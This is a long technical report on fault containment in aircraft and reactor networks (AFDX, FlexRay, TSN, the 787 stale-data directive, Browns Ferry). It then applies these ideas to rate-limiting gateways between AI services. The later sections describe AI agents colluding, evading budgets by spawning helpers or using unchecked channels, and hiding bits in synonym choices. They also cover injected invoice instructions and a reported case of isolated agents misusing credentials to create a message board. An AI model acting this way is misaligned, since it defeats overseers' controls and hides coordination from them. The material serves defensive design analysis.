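Some uncertainty remains even if no test causes babbling. If a share p of all faults causes babbling, the chance of seeing none in n random tests is about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when p × n is 3, so after 35,680 tests without babbling, engineers can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/35,680, or 0.0084%. If one fault occurs every 10,000 hours, this puts the rate of babbling failures below 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ would take about 300,000 tests without babbling.

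This calculation also assumes that the injected faults are a random sample of those that occur in service. Flipping bits evenly across a model does not guarantee this, because heat, vibration, radiation and bad solder joints affect some parts of a real chip more than others. Blanc and colleagues warn that different injection methods give different results.

The mistakes these tests uncover are much more reliable evidence than the percentages. Engineers did not need to know how often checksum faults occur to see that one should never stop four nodes. They could correct the mistake and inject the same fault again to test the correction.

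### Failures during start-up

FlexRay networks are also vulnerable before their schedule begins. One node takes the lead and sends start-up frames for several cycles, and the others set their clocks by them. In 2014, Kordes, Vermeulen and colleagues, in *Startup error detection and containment*, simulated three faults that can prevent this or disrupt the network afterwards:

- The leading node resets partway through. The others abandon the attempt, the same node takes the lead again, and the cycle may repeat indefinitely.
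- A node can transmit but not receive. It doesn't know that another node has taken the lead, so it transmits over that node's frames until all the nodes have used up their permitted attempts.
- A babbling node sends noise or frames at the wrong times.

Earlier work had described these faults. The FlexRay consortium had also published a draft for a central guardian, but it didn't have enough detail to build one. Kordes and colleagues added detectors for all three faults to the design of a FlexRay switch with six branches. For each fault, they confirmed that it disrupted the network, then let the guardian disconnect the branch with the faulty node. The network started normally every time.

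The guardian could later reconnect the node that had kept resetting and the one that could not receive, because neither disturbed a running network. But it had to keep the babbling node disconnected. Disconnecting a branch also cuts off any healthy nodes on it, so designers need to put enough start-up nodes on other branches.

The babbling detector took less than half a percent of the guardian's chip area, and the circuitry for identifying which branch the faulty signal came from took almost 20%. The central guardian needed about a third more area than the original switch.

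Kordes and colleagues simulated three known scenarios instead of injecting faults at random, so their results show that the detectors recognise those scenarios but do not give a percentage of faults contained. Random injection would be more likely to find a fourth scenario. They planned to test the guardian on real hardware next.

### Time-Triggered Ethernet

In *Fault Injection Framework for Time Triggered Ethernet* (2018), Onwuchekwa, Foo and Obermaisser put a programmable chip into the cable between an end system and a switch. The chip read the start of each frame to identify its traffic type. It could then damage, delay or remove the frame without any changes to the end system or the switch.

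Onwuchekwa and colleagues damaged about every third frame, 105 in all, and the switch discarded every one, whether time-triggered, rate-constrained or ordinary. In another test, the chip removed 118 frames and none reached the receiver, which mainly confirms that the test equipment worked. The equipment could also imitate babbling, but these experiments did not include it.

In *Performance evaluation of deterministic communication in the railway domain*, Onwuchekwa and Obermaisser (2019) tested babbling on real hardware for a train network. They connected four train sections that exchanged brake and door commands, heating controls, camera images and diagnostic data, then made one section flood the network.

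The test began with the Ethernet profile that trains already use, which separates traffic into groups and gives brake and door commands the highest priority. The flood of traffic delayed camera images and diagnostic data from other sections because they travelled in the same direction. Brake and door commands travelled the other way on separate wires, so the test's layout partly protected them. A brake message sent in the same direction as the flood would have had to rely on its priority.

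Onwuchekwa and Obermaisser then set up the same applications with Time-Triggered Ethernet switches, replacing the traffic groups with virtual links. They considered this network suitable for carrying critical and ordinary train traffic together.

### Few public tests of AFDX policing

Few tests of policing in AFDX switches are public, and there seem to be none from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Deterministic OpenFlow* (2015), in which Heise, Geyer and Obermaisser, two of whom worked for Airbus Group, tried to make an ordinary commercial switch behave like an AFDX switch. They used a Hewlett Packard switch with OpenFlow, a protocol for controlling how switches forward traffic, and gave each virtual link a token bucket.

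One test of the token buckets sent minimum-size frames at full speed and measured how many got through. For limits between 1 and 10,000 kilobits per second, the accepted traffic matched the limit to within about 0.2%. Policing added no measurable delay to normal frame forwarding.

They then imitated a babbling end system that transmitted at up to the full speed of the cable. Without policing, the flood affected all other traffic badly enough to make the network unusable. This result on real equipment matches the delay calculation for a port with an unlimited sender.

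The commercial switch still could not replace the one in an aircraft. Its hardware could recognise only 512 flows, fewer than the busiest switch in the studied aircraft configuration handles. It could handle further flows in software, but forwarding these took 30 to 100 times longer. The switch also could not police them, so nothing would have limited a babbling sender on one of those flows.

Heise and colleagues also measured a Rockwell Collins AFDX switch of the type used on the A380 and A350, but they ran the babbling test on the Hewlett Packard switch. Their result supports the principle of policing, but they did not run this test on the hardware that airliners rely on. Manufacturers can run such tests themselves. AIM (2005), a supplier of AFDX test equipment, lists wrong checksums, frame sizes and gaps among the errors that a traffic generator should be able to produce. The results probably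 go into certification files, which manufacturers rarely publish.

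## What certification and service experience show

Aviation authorities approve a network such as AFDX only as part of a particular aircraft (Lee, Rachlin and Scandura, 2005, *Handbook for Ethernet-Based Aviation Databuses*). The maker of each new aircraft therefore has to show that its network is safe, even if the same switches already fly on another aircraft type.

### What regulators ask

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for the handbook but does not treat it as official policy. The handbook builds on CAST-16, a 2003 position paper in which an international group of certification authorities set out 52 criteria for aircraft networks. One criterion is that the aircraft maker should consider "babbling/jabbering devices", and another concerns overloaded switches.

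AFDX has features that help with several of the criteria, but the aircraft maker still has to show that they work on its own network:

| Criterion | AFDX feature | What the aircraft maker still has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Babbling devices | Policing | The switches enforce the right budget for every virtual link |
| Overloaded switches and full buffers | Fixed budgets | The longest possible queue fits in each switch's memory |
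| Loss of part of the network | Two separate networks | One cause cannot disable both |
| Control of the configuration | One file for all switches | Each aircraft carries the file that engineers analysed |

The maker first works out what would happen if each aircraft function failed, which determines how reliable the network has to be. It then gives the authority a plan for demonstrating safety, and the authority comments on it in one or more rounds. According to Lee and colleagues, the evidence can include mathematical proof, extensive testing and code reviews. The maker must also define how the network performs after a failure, when the maximum delays may be longer.

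Other standards set out how to develop the equipment, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for hardware. Zaehring's Boeing presentation, *Introduction to Aerospace Network Certification §/JAR25.1309 / CS25* (2021), adds DO-297, for computers that several functions share. These standards require a more rigorous process for more critical equipment. A rigorous process makes design errors less likely, but it doesn't show how many remain.

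### Getting the tables right

An AFDX switch enforces whatever budgets are in its table, so the aircraft maker has to show that the table is right. Lee and colleagues ask for interface control documents, which describe what each computer sends and receives, and for an analysis of the total load. Engineers can use these documents to set a budget for each virtual link, then calculate the longest queue and delay at every switch port. Lee and colleagues also recommend testing the network with real aircraft instruments and with a generator that imitates their traffic and can increase the load.

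Tests with normal traffic are much better at finding budgets that are too small than budgets that are too large. Take the link from the flight manager to the cockpit display, which carries a frame of up to 625 bytes every 8 milliseconds. If the switch's table mistakenly gives the interval as 16 milliseconds, the switch discards every other full-size frame. The second network discards the same frames, because its switches load the same file. But the discard counters start rising as soon as the system is turned on, so engineers will probably find the mistake on the ground.

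Suppose the table gives the interval as 1 millisecond by mistake. The flight manager still sends a frame every 8 milliseconds, the switch discards nothing, and every test with normal traffic succeeds. The mistake matters only if the flight manager's end system babbles. The switch then lets through 5.16 megabits per second instead of 645 kilobits, and the calculated delays for other computers may be wrong. To find the mistake before that happens, engineers have to compare the loaded file with the one they analysed, or flood the link as a test.

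The risk returns whenever someone changes the network. Lee and colleagues call control over new or modified equipment "an absolute necessity", for the fleet and for each aircraft. Any change to the configuration also requires more certification work. These changes are hard to avoid because aircraft stay in service for more than 20 years, while manufacturers of commercial electronics replace their products much sooner.

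### The Boeing 787's check for stale data

In March 2020, the FAA ordered airlines to switch the power on their Boeing 787s off and on at regular intervals. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the aircraft's central computer system could lose its check for stale data after 51 days of continuous power.

The 787's common data network is an AFDX-type network that carries all the flight-critical data, including airspeed, altitude and engine readings. The security company IOActive (2020) lists two ARINC 664 Part 7 switches in each central computer cabinet.

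The FAA was concerned that if the check was lost and a switch also failed, the displays could show old data as if they were current. The possible consequences it lists include misleading attitude, altitude and airspeed on both pilots' displays, and misleading readings for both engines. The airspeed might be wrong with no failure message and no stall or overspeed warning.

Policing cannot stop a faulty switch from delivering old data. If the switch holds a frame containing an airspeed reading for three seconds before sending it on, the frame still has a valid address, size and checksum, and it fits within the link's budget. Its sequence number may also be the next in order. To detect that the reading is old, the receiver needs either the time when the sending computer measured it or the time the frame spent in transit.

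Receivers need to check the age of their data even when policing works perfectly. If a computer babbles and its receivers get no usable frames, a display that keeps showing the last good value can mislead the pilots.

Losing the check also undermines the reliability calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that a switch fails in this way once in 100,000 hours and that the age check is independently not working for one hour in every 100,000. The probability of both together is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁹. If the check always fails after 51 days, the probability from then on is that of the switch failure alone, 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10,000 times the limit. Duplicate computers may not help, because those started at the same time would also lose the check at the same time.

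The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) puts the worldwide 787 fleet at 961 aircraft, 196 of them registered in the United States. Until then, no rule had required airlines to switch a 787 off at least every 51 days. The notification gives the limit as "51 days (1,000 hours)", but 51 days is 1,224 hours. The binding directive gives the limit only in days.

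Neither document gives the technical cause or mentions a flight on which pilots saw stale data. The directive is therefore good evidence that a dangerous design error can get through certification, but it doesn't show how often such errors cause harm in flight. The FAA called the power cycling an interim measure and was working with Boeing on a permanent one. The Australian regulator, CASA, still listed the directive in its *Airworthiness directives* in January 2026.

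### The shutdown at Browns Ferry

The best-documented case of excessive traffic occurred at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama. On 19 August 2006, both pumps that circulate water through the Unit 3 reactor stopped, and the operators shut the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the event in an information notice, *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007).

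The pump speed controllers had stopped responding. They were on a 10-megabit Ethernet network with many other devices, including a water purification system's controller, which failed at the same time. The NRC explains that on a basic Ethernet network every device has to read each broadcast packet, even one meant for another device. At 10 megabits per second, up to 14,880 of the shortest frames can arrive every second. A device that cannot keep up may respond late or lock up.

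The plant's operator concluded that excessive traffic had made the pump controllers fail. There is strong evidence that it could have. Plant staff tested the controllers and found that they failed at traffic levels the existing network could reach, and the NRC found similar results in industry test reports. Excessive traffic is a credible explanation for the failure that day, but it is less certain that it was the cause.

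Nobody established where the traffic came from. According to the NRC's notice, the operator could not tell whether the purification controller had caused the problem or had failed because of traffic from somewhere else. The controller's manufacturer thought the second explanation more likely. The Register (2007) cited the notice but reported that the controller appeared to have flooded the network. When two members of Congress asked whether the NRC had conclusively determined the source, the NRC (2007) answered no, but it ruled out a cause outside the plant.

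Browns Ferry may therefore not have been a case of a babbling idiot. A spokesman for the plant's owner told The Register that the network connected a very large number of controllers and could receive more information than it could handle. A limit on each sender would have contained the fault if one device flooded the network, but if many healthy devices together sent too much, engineers would have needed the kind of load analysis that CAST-16 requires.

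Before restarting the reactor, the operator disconnected the pump controllers from the network. It then developed a firewall that limits the connections and traffic reaching vulnerable devices, and installed one at each unit's pump and purification controllers. These firewalls protect only the devices behind them, whereas an AFDX switch protects the whole network by stopping excess traffic near the sender. But the firewalls work wherever the traffic comes from, so the operator could install them without finding the source.

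The reactor's safety systems worked as designed, and the NRC classified the failed controllers as non-safety equipment. Losing the pumps still put the reactor into a potentially unstable condition, with high power and low water flow. The NRC warned other plants that adding incompatible devices, or expanding a network without an overall plan, can cause failures like this, though it did not say that either had happened at Browns Ferry. The handbook raises a similar concern about uncontrolled changes to aircraft networks.

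### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

AFDX has been in airline service since the A380, and IEEE 802.1's 2021 comparison notes that the approach has already passed certification. The comparison gives no figures for how often a switch has had to contain a babbling computer in flight, so it offers little evidence of how well policing works in service.

Such events could easily stay out of public view. If policing works, the aircraft loses one computer's data, a discard counter rises, and maintenance staff replace the computer, which may look to them like any other broken unit. Regulators publish directives about unsafe conditions, and a fault that the switch contained may never create one.

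A lack of reported failures is therefore weak evidence that policing works unless we know how often it had to act. Suppose that, across the whole fleet, five end systems have babbled and the switches contained all five. Even if policing failed 45% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance that it would contain all five. If no end system has ever babbled in flight, the service record contains no test of policing.

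Even a large fleet's flight hours would not show that babbling is rare enough for the most critical functions. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 4,000 hours a year for ten years, and babbling never disables a network. From those 40 million hours, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that bound is 75 times the limit for those functions. Airlines and manufacturers could provide much better evidence by publishing how often their switches discarded excess frames and what happened to other traffic at the time.

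### From AFDX to Time-Sensitive Networking

In November 2025, IEEE and SAE, an engineering society that writes aerospace standards, published a joint standard for aircraft and spacecraft networks. It is called both IEEE 802.1DP and SAE AS6675 (IEEE 802.1, *P802.1DP*). Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) has many options for different industries, and the standard selects the ones that aerospace networks need.

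Jabbar (2024), in *TSN Profile for Aerospace Overview*, described the draft while he was its editor. It kept much of AFDX's approach:

- Each stream, the TSN equivalent of a virtual link, has a fixed route.
- Switches filter and police each stream separately.
- The network can send duplicate frames and remove the extra copies.
- Engineers prepare the configuration files in advance with a central design tool.

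The draft also had versions for networks with synchronised clocks and cycles of about a millisecond. Slower networks could run without a common clock, as AFDX does. In *Per Stream Queues and Shaping for Aerospace Profile P802.1DP*, Jabbar (2024) proposed that sending devices also shape each stream separately, as AFDX end systems do.

*IEEE P802.1DP Stream Isolation* (Jabbar, 2022) stated the aim that one failed device or application should not disrupt anyone else's streams. *Aerospace Stream Isolation options* (Jabbar, 2022) estimates that policing every stream at every switch to achieve this may require about 4,000 entries in each switch. Treating all of a device's streams as one would need only 100 to 500, but a failure in one stream would then affect all the others from that device. Virtual links that share an AFDX account have the same weakness.

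TSN already included per-stream filtering and policing, which IEEE 802.1's *P802.1Qci* describes as a way to detect and limit disruptive transmissions. But in the 2021 comparison, IEEE 802.1 found three AFDX checks that seemed to be missing:

- **Arrival port:** TSN's policing had no check for frames that arrived at the wrong port, although another switch feature might be able to reject them.
- **Minimum size:** A switch could discard frames that were too long for a stream, but not ones that were too short.
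- **Frame-based policing:** A switch could count a stream's bytes, but could not charge a full-size frame for every short one.

The comparison treated the arrival port check as a requirement, and manufacturers can add it to their products. Microchip's technical manual *Per Stream Filtering and Policing* describes a switch that identifies a frame's stream by both its arrival port and its contents. Engineers could set such a switch to discard any frame that doesn't match a known stream.

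The other two gaps seemed less serious in 2021, as long as policing protected bandwidth and queue space in some other way. *Filtering Enhancements for Dependable Networks* (Jabbar and Markham, 2026) later showed how a short frame can disrupt a TSN network that uses time slots.

In their example, two computers, A and C, send frames at one gigabit per second. A's 625-byte frame passes through two switches, while C's 1,500-byte frame goes directly to the second. The second switch should forward A's frame from 14 to 19 microseconds after the start of the cycle, and C's from 22 to 34.

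Suppose a fault makes C send only 500 bytes. C starts at the right time, but its frame finishes arriving at 11 microseconds instead of 19. The frame joins the queue just ahead of A's frame and leaves at 14 microseconds, in A's slot. A's frame no longer fits in the remaining time, so it waits until 22 microseconds. A third switch with time windows would discard both frames because they would arrive at the wrong time.

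C has caused the loss of A's data while staying within its budget and time window. This can't happen on an AFDX network, because its frames have no reserved slots. If C sends a shorter frame there, A's frame waits no longer than it would behind a full-size one. TSN's slots make its timing more precise, but they also make the minimum frame size more important.

Engineers can avoid the problem without a new check by leaving longer gaps between frames, but this wastes capacity. Jabbar (2026), in *Filtering Enhancements For Scheduled Networks*, calculates how much for a 1,000-byte frame, which takes 8 microseconds to send. If a faulty sender shortened the frame to 64 bytes, it would arrive about 7.5 microseconds early. The reserved time therefore has to be almost twice as long, so scheduled traffic can use only about half of the cable's capacity. If the switch discarded anything shorter than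 900 bytes, an extra 0.8 microseconds would be enough.

In July 2026, Jabbar proposed adding a minimum size check to IEEE 802.1Q, the general standard for Ethernet switches. This would reduce the need for frame-based policing, as the same check does in AFDX.

Early adoption of the aerospace standard has been mainly military. Jabbar (September 2025) reported in *IEEE P802.1DP/SAE AS6677 Update* that the US Army had chosen it for current and future ground vehicles, and that some military helicopter programmes already required it. Suppliers were selling switches and end systems for these markets, but industry groups were still discussing how to test products for compliance. By October 2026 the published standard was 11 months old, far too new to have a service record like that of AFDX.

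## The argument for similar limits between AI services

An AI service that makes too many requests can overload another service that many others depend on, much as a babbling computer fills a shared bus. Switches and guardians contain that computer without anyone knowing what is wrong with it. Limits that work the same way would be useful between AI services, because engineers often can't explain why a trained model behaves as it does.

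### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI doesn't have to be a single agent with broad goals of its own. In his alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), many systems each perform a limited task, including developing new services, and together they can eventually do anything a general agent could.

Machine translation is his main example of a bounded task. A translation system may need to know a great deal about the world, but its task ends when it has translated the sentence. Gaining more computers or avoiding shutdown would not help it do that.

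Drexler offers CAIS partly as a description of how companies already develop AI and partly as advice. He doesn't claim it is inherently safe. He sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects that some combinations of services could behave unexpectedly. Gradient Institute (2025) similarly argues that agents based on language models may each be safe alone but unsafe as a group.

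Drexler's 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides large projects into separate tasks. AI systems compete to propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents carry out the steps on budget and on schedule, while other systems monitor them and report to people. The essay doesn't describe a mechanism for stopping an agent that exceeds its budget, but something like an AFDX switch could serve as one.

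### Control without understanding

Drexler expects trained models to remain hard to understand, so he looks for ways to control them from outside, such as restricting the information they receive. A service cannot pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. For example, other services cannot get a customer's bank details from a translation service that never received them.

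Another is to restrict resources. Services that compete on speed and price have limited time and computing power, which gives developers a reason to leave out abilities the task doesn't need. This pressure applies during development, whereas an AFDX account is a hard limit on a running system. Rate limits between services therefore go further than what Drexler proposed.

Drexler also suggests restricting which services a system can reach, or at least monitoring which ones it uses. A system that organises food production would reasonably contact services for cooking and delivery, but contacting one that can help put neurotoxins in food might trigger a warning. He presents all these measures as possibilities to explore and doesn't claim that any of them is necessary or sufficient.

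### Conditions that make collusion harder

Drexler wants AI systems to check one another's work. A common objection is that very capable systems would collude against the people relying on those checks. He answers with a list of conditions that make collusion difficult. The 2019 list has five, none of which concerns communication. The 2025 essay includes a sixth, the fourth item here:

- Many systems would have to take part.
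- Collusion fails if even one system refuses.
- The systems have different histories and objectives.
- Information can flow only through limited channels.
- Each system makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do.
- The systems lack shared knowledge of their strategic situation.

Suppose three AI reviewers check a design that contains a deliberate flaw, and each has an even chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, all three fail to report it one time in eight. If they are copies of one model and always react alike, they all fail to report it half the time. Aircraft designers likewise can multiply the failure probabilities of duplicate computers only if the computers fail independently. Limiting the channels between AI reviewers helps to preserve their independence, because they can't agree on what to hide if they can't communicate.

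### Where the comparison comes from

Drexler doesn't seem to have based any of this on aircraft networks. His 2019 report cites no work on avionics, and the closest reference is a formal proof about an operating system kernel.

An article in UX Magazine draws a looser comparison with aircraft, likening the ARINC standards to MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to tools, because both give separate systems a common way to communicate. Several recent papers on isolating AI agents borrow from operating systems instead. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares agents with processes, the running programs that an operating system keeps apart, and gives each agent its own resource budget. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes giving each tool call only the data it needs, through explicit input and output channels. In the agents studied, successive tools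 shared the same model context, the text the model works from. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) treats communication between agents as one of five boundaries where isolation can fail.

The comparison with AFDX and bus guardians is an analogy. Designers can draw on it when setting limits on traffic between AI services, but the proofs, tests and service record of aircraft networks are not evidence that those limits would work.

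### Translating the parts

The main parts of an aircraft network have fairly close counterparts:

| Aircraft network | AI services |
| --- | --- |
| Virtual link | A fixed list of which services each one may call |
| Bandwidth allocation gap and account | A budget of calls, tokens or money per period |
| Check of the arrival port | Verified identity of the caller |
| Policing switch or bus guardian | A gateway that the service cannot alter |

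A gateway sits outside the services, and their messages or tool calls must pass through it. For example, an invoice-checking service's list of permitted calls might include a document search but not the payment service. If someone hides a malicious instruction in an invoice, the service then can't order a payment directly, even if it follows the instruction.

The closest working example is the system in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026). An agent that delegates a task can pass on only permissions that it already has and that the administrator has granted to the receiving agent. Permissions can therefore shrink but not grow as a task moves down a chain of agents.

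Budgets are harder to carry over from AFDX to AI services. An AFDX frame has a maximum size, so limiting the number of frames also limits the number of bytes. A call to an AI service, however, may contain a short question or a 300-page contract. The gateway could count tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write (unrelated to the tokens in a "token bucket"), or it could track spending. It may also need to limit the number of calls, because even a short call takes some processing. AFDX has the same difficulty with short frames when a switch counts only bytes.

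Calls can also multiply. If a request makes one service call five others, and each of those services calls five more, for three levels in all, the request causes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 calls, although no service has made more than five. A budget for each service would not limit this total. Zhan and colleagues apply time limits and quotas to a task and all its descendants as a group.

An AFDX switch identifies a sender by its cable. AI services may share a computer and a network connection, so a gateway has to identify them in another way, such as by a secret key. But a service can leak its key or pass it to another service. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by not giving agents keys to the message system or to devices. Agents send their requests to a supervising program on the same computer. That program holds the keys and passes on only permitted requests.

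The supervising program also stops tasks that exceed their limits. It resembles a local bus guardian, because it shares a computer with the agents it restrains and relies on the operating system to keep them from changing it. A gateway on a separate computer would be more like a central guardian. A limit written only into the service's instructions would be like an AFDX shaper without a policing switch, since the fault that causes excess calls could also make the service ignore the limit.

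### One service in a retry loop

Suppose services A, B and C all use D, a document search service. D handles one call at a time and takes 50 milliseconds for each, so it can answer 20 calls a second. A, B and C each normally make four calls a second, or 12 in total.

A configuration error now makes C resend a call if it gets no answer within 10 milliseconds. D can never answer that quickly, so C sends 100 calls a second. To contain this, a gateway could give each service an allowance that holds at most ten calls and refills at five calls per second.

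| | No limit | With the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls reaching D | 108 per second | about 13 per second |
| Growth of D's queue | 88 calls per second | none |
| Time A waits for an answer after 10 seconds | about 44 seconds | at most 1.5 seconds |

Without a limit, about seven seconds into the fault, A's calls start to take more than 30 seconds. If A is set to time out after 30 seconds and retry, its retries add to the overload.

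The gateway lets through at most 15 of C's calls in the first second and about five in each later one. In the worst case, calculated as for an AFDX port, all three accounts are full and all three services use them at once. D then receives 30 calls together and takes 1.5 seconds to answer them. After that the queue shrinks, because the budgets add up to 15 calls a second and D can handle 20.

C still doesn't work. D answers the calls that get through, but only after C has stopped waiting, so any task that depends on C fails. A and B keep working only because each has its own account. If all three shared one account of 15 calls a second, C's calls would use about 93% of it, and A would get a call through only about once every two seconds.

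The calculation also depends on the size of the calls. If C's calls contained long documents that each took D two seconds to process, five calls a second would create ten seconds of work every second. D would be overloaded even though C stayed within its budget. The gateway would have to limit tokens or processing time to prevent this.

If D runs on rented computers and its owner automatically adds more when demand rises, the fault may not noticeably delay A and B, but it will increase the bill. At two cents a call, 100 calls a second cost $7,200 an hour, compared with $360 for five a second. A spending limit would catch this even without a noticeable delay.

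The gateway also has to reject excess calls with little computation. If it used a language model to inspect every message before checking the budget, C's calls could overload the gateway. ARINC avoids this problem by requiring switches to check frames as fast as they can arrive.

### Demand that nobody knows in advance

Engineers can set AFDX budgets before a flight because aircraft computers send known data at regular intervals. Demand for AI services is much less predictable. C might need to make 40 calls a second at the end of the month, when most invoices arrive. A budget of five calls a second would reject 35 of those 40 legitimate calls, but a budget of 40 would let C overload D.

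D's owner could reserve enough capacity for all three services to make 40 calls a second each at the same time. D would then need capacity for 120 calls a second, and 90% of it would be idle at the normal load of 12. Aircraft makers accept this kind of waste because a late message can be dangerous, but few businesses would pay for it.

The alternative is to change budgets during operation. Engineers could check each change with network calculus, as they can for Time-Sensitive Networking. But a faulty service could exploit an adjustable budget, unlike the fixed budgets in an AFDX switch. A person or system other than the requesting service would therefore have to approve any increase.

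Rejecting a call can also do more harm than discarding a frame. If a switch discards an altitude reading, another normally follows within a fraction of a second, but a rejected call might be the only report of a fraudulent invoice. The gateway should therefore queue a limited number of calls, or notify callers of rejections so that they can try again later.

### Harm within the budget

Traffic budgets don't stop wrong data on an aircraft network, and they are an even weaker defence between AI services, whose messages can contain instructions. A service can send "Delete all customer records" without exceeding its budget, because the message is only four words long and has to be sent only once.

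Wrong information can also spread through normal traffic. Zhan and colleagues tested a smart home in which an AI assistant receives a request every two seconds on average and operates a lamp in response to 30% of them. If a planning agent gives the assistant a corrupted schedule, the assistant sends wrong lamp commands about every seven seconds, as often as it would send correct ones. No agent exceeds its permissions or budget. Such errors can be hard to notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty messages between agents in which about a fifth of the failures produced no immediate signal.

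Airlock deals with this by recording which agent read which data. When something raises an alarm about the schedule, the system traces every agent that read it, directly or through other agents, and stops either all their work or only their dangerous actions. A program that controls other devices without reading the schedule can continue. This goes beyond what an AFDX switch does, but it works only after another detector has recognised that the schedule is wrong.

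Permissions are also harder to combine than budgets. An engineer can add up the budgets of all the services that call D and compare the total with D's capacity, but can't add up the effects of permitted actions in the same way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how an automated task can pass separate checks of the network, the user's identity, the device and the data even though the user has no right to perform the whole task. It proposes a single decision point with access to the agent's entire plan. This component has to judge what the agent intends, so it loses the main advantage of rate limits, which is that they work without understanding the sender.

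### A sender that looks for another route

Aircraft fault hypotheses cover computers that break. A broken end system may flood its own cable, but it doesn't cause another end system to send frames for it. *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026) describes a related aircraft standard, ARINC 653, which gives programs on a shared computer fixed, separate portions of memory and time to inhibit "unintended fault propagation".

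An AI agent trying to finish a task might treat a rejected call as an obstacle and look for a way around it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents based on language models can adapt their strategies, and that they fail less predictably than software that follows fixed rules. If C has used up its budget, it could ask A to call D instead. It could also start 20 helpers, each with a budget of five calls a second, and get back its 100 calls a second. Counting the helpers' calls against C's budget would close that route, but C might find another, such as a shared file that no gateway checks.

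Zhan and colleagues do not claim to contain agents that adaptively evade their controls. This exclusion matters in practice because, by their account, OpenAI's agents used credentials for a shared software repository to create a message board in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

### Can anyone constrain communication?

Critics of Drexler's argument doubt that people can meaningfully constrain communication between models that interact over the internet. They expect companies to deploy many models online because the models earn money there.

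Drexler replied that the objection misses his aim, which was to refute others' claim that highly capable systems would inevitably collude. A single workable arrangement without collusion is enough to refute it. Insecure internet channels might cause one of his six conditions to fail for the systems that use them, but that would not show that the condition fails everywhere or that the other five fail too.

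This is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether limits will probably work for its own services. That depends largely on whether the services can communicate through channels the gateway doesn't control. A company could run ten services on its own computers and connect them only through the gateway. But a service that can post text on public websites could leave messages for any other service that reads those sites.

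Services can still hide messages in traffic that passes through a complete gateway. Suppose C is allowed to send five messages a second and hides one bit in each by choosing between two words with the same meaning. In a day it can send 432,000 hidden bits, enough for about 9,000 words of English. A limit of 100 messages a day would reduce this to about a dozen characters. But if two services already share a plan, one can still tell the other to begin with a single bit.

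Services might also coordinate without messages. Very capable systems could each work out that they would all do better by cooperating, and copies of one model might make the same choice. Drexler answers that such systems would also infer that judges and competitors unlike themselves exist, and would recognise collusion as too risky. That seems plausible if the judges are different, but a traffic limit can't make them different. Drexler has argued separately that limits can still help with copies if the copies' plan depends on information that only some of them have. He has also pointed out that services without a shared clock would find it harder to act at the same moment.

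### Accidental overload and deliberate coordination

The argument for budgets is strongest when the overload is accidental. Engineers can calculate how long healthy services will wait if every call passes through the gateway, call size is limited, and the combined budgets don't exceed the receiving service's capacity. They don't have to know whether the excess came from a retry loop, a software update or a model error.

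Part of this protection also holds against a hostile service. Like a babbling computer behind an AFDX switch, a service that tries to flood D through a working gateway can't exceed its budget. But services can usually coordinate without flooding anything, so a rate limit that stops C's retry loop may barely slow them down.

The fixed list of permitted calls is more useful against coordination. Ten services have 90 possible one-way connections between them. If their tasks require only 12, the gateway can block the other 78, and people or other AI systems can examine the remaining traffic much more closely. This makes collusion harder to arrange and easier to notice, but preventing it still depends on Drexler's other conditions, especially that checkers differ from the services they check.

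Limits could also block warnings from those checkers. If a service that reviews C's work has used up its budget on routine questions, the gateway might reject its warning that C is behaving suspiciously. Warnings therefore need a separate connection with its own budget, just as an aircraft designer can give important data its own virtual link.

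## What measurements and incidents show about AI services

Since 2025, researchers have measured how groups of AI agents fail when they share a language model or depend on one another's messages. An agent is an AI service that works through a task in many steps, usually calling a language model at each one.

Sharing a model can cause failures even when no agent is faulty. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes starting eleven copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the same time on one account. Connection failures ended three of them after each had used about 45,000 tokens. The provider had enough capacity for all eleven, and Agyemang and colleagues think that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented the failures.

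### How HiveMind spaces out requests

HiveMind is a gateway that passes agents' requests on to the model's interface. Its admission control limits how many requests run at once, five by default for Anthropic's models, and makes the others wait. HiveMind also counts requests and tokens over the past minute and pauses agents before they reach the provider's limit.

HiveMind adjusts its limit on simultaneous requests using a rule from TCP, the protocol that controls most internet traffic. It raises the limit by 0.5 at each update while the provider's average response time is within the target, and halves it if responses become too slow or a request fails. One error therefore cuts a limit of 5 to 2.5, and returning to 5 takes five good updates.

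HiveMind's circuit breaker rejects every new request for ten seconds if at least half of the last 20 requests fail. It then lets one request through as a test and returns to normal if that request succeeds. HiveMind also resends failed requests, roughly doubling the delay after each attempt, so the only effect on the agent is a slower answer.

These limits protect the provider's interface more than they protect the agents from one another. Because all the agents share the five places, a runaway agent that sends many requests at once could occupy most of them, much as a babbling computer uses up a shared AFDX account. If its requests cause enough errors, the circuit breaker cuts off the healthy agents too.

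### Failure rates with and without HiveMind

Agyemang and colleagues ran their main tests on a simulated server that imitated Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces. Each simulated agent made a series of calls and stopped at the first error it could not recover from.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
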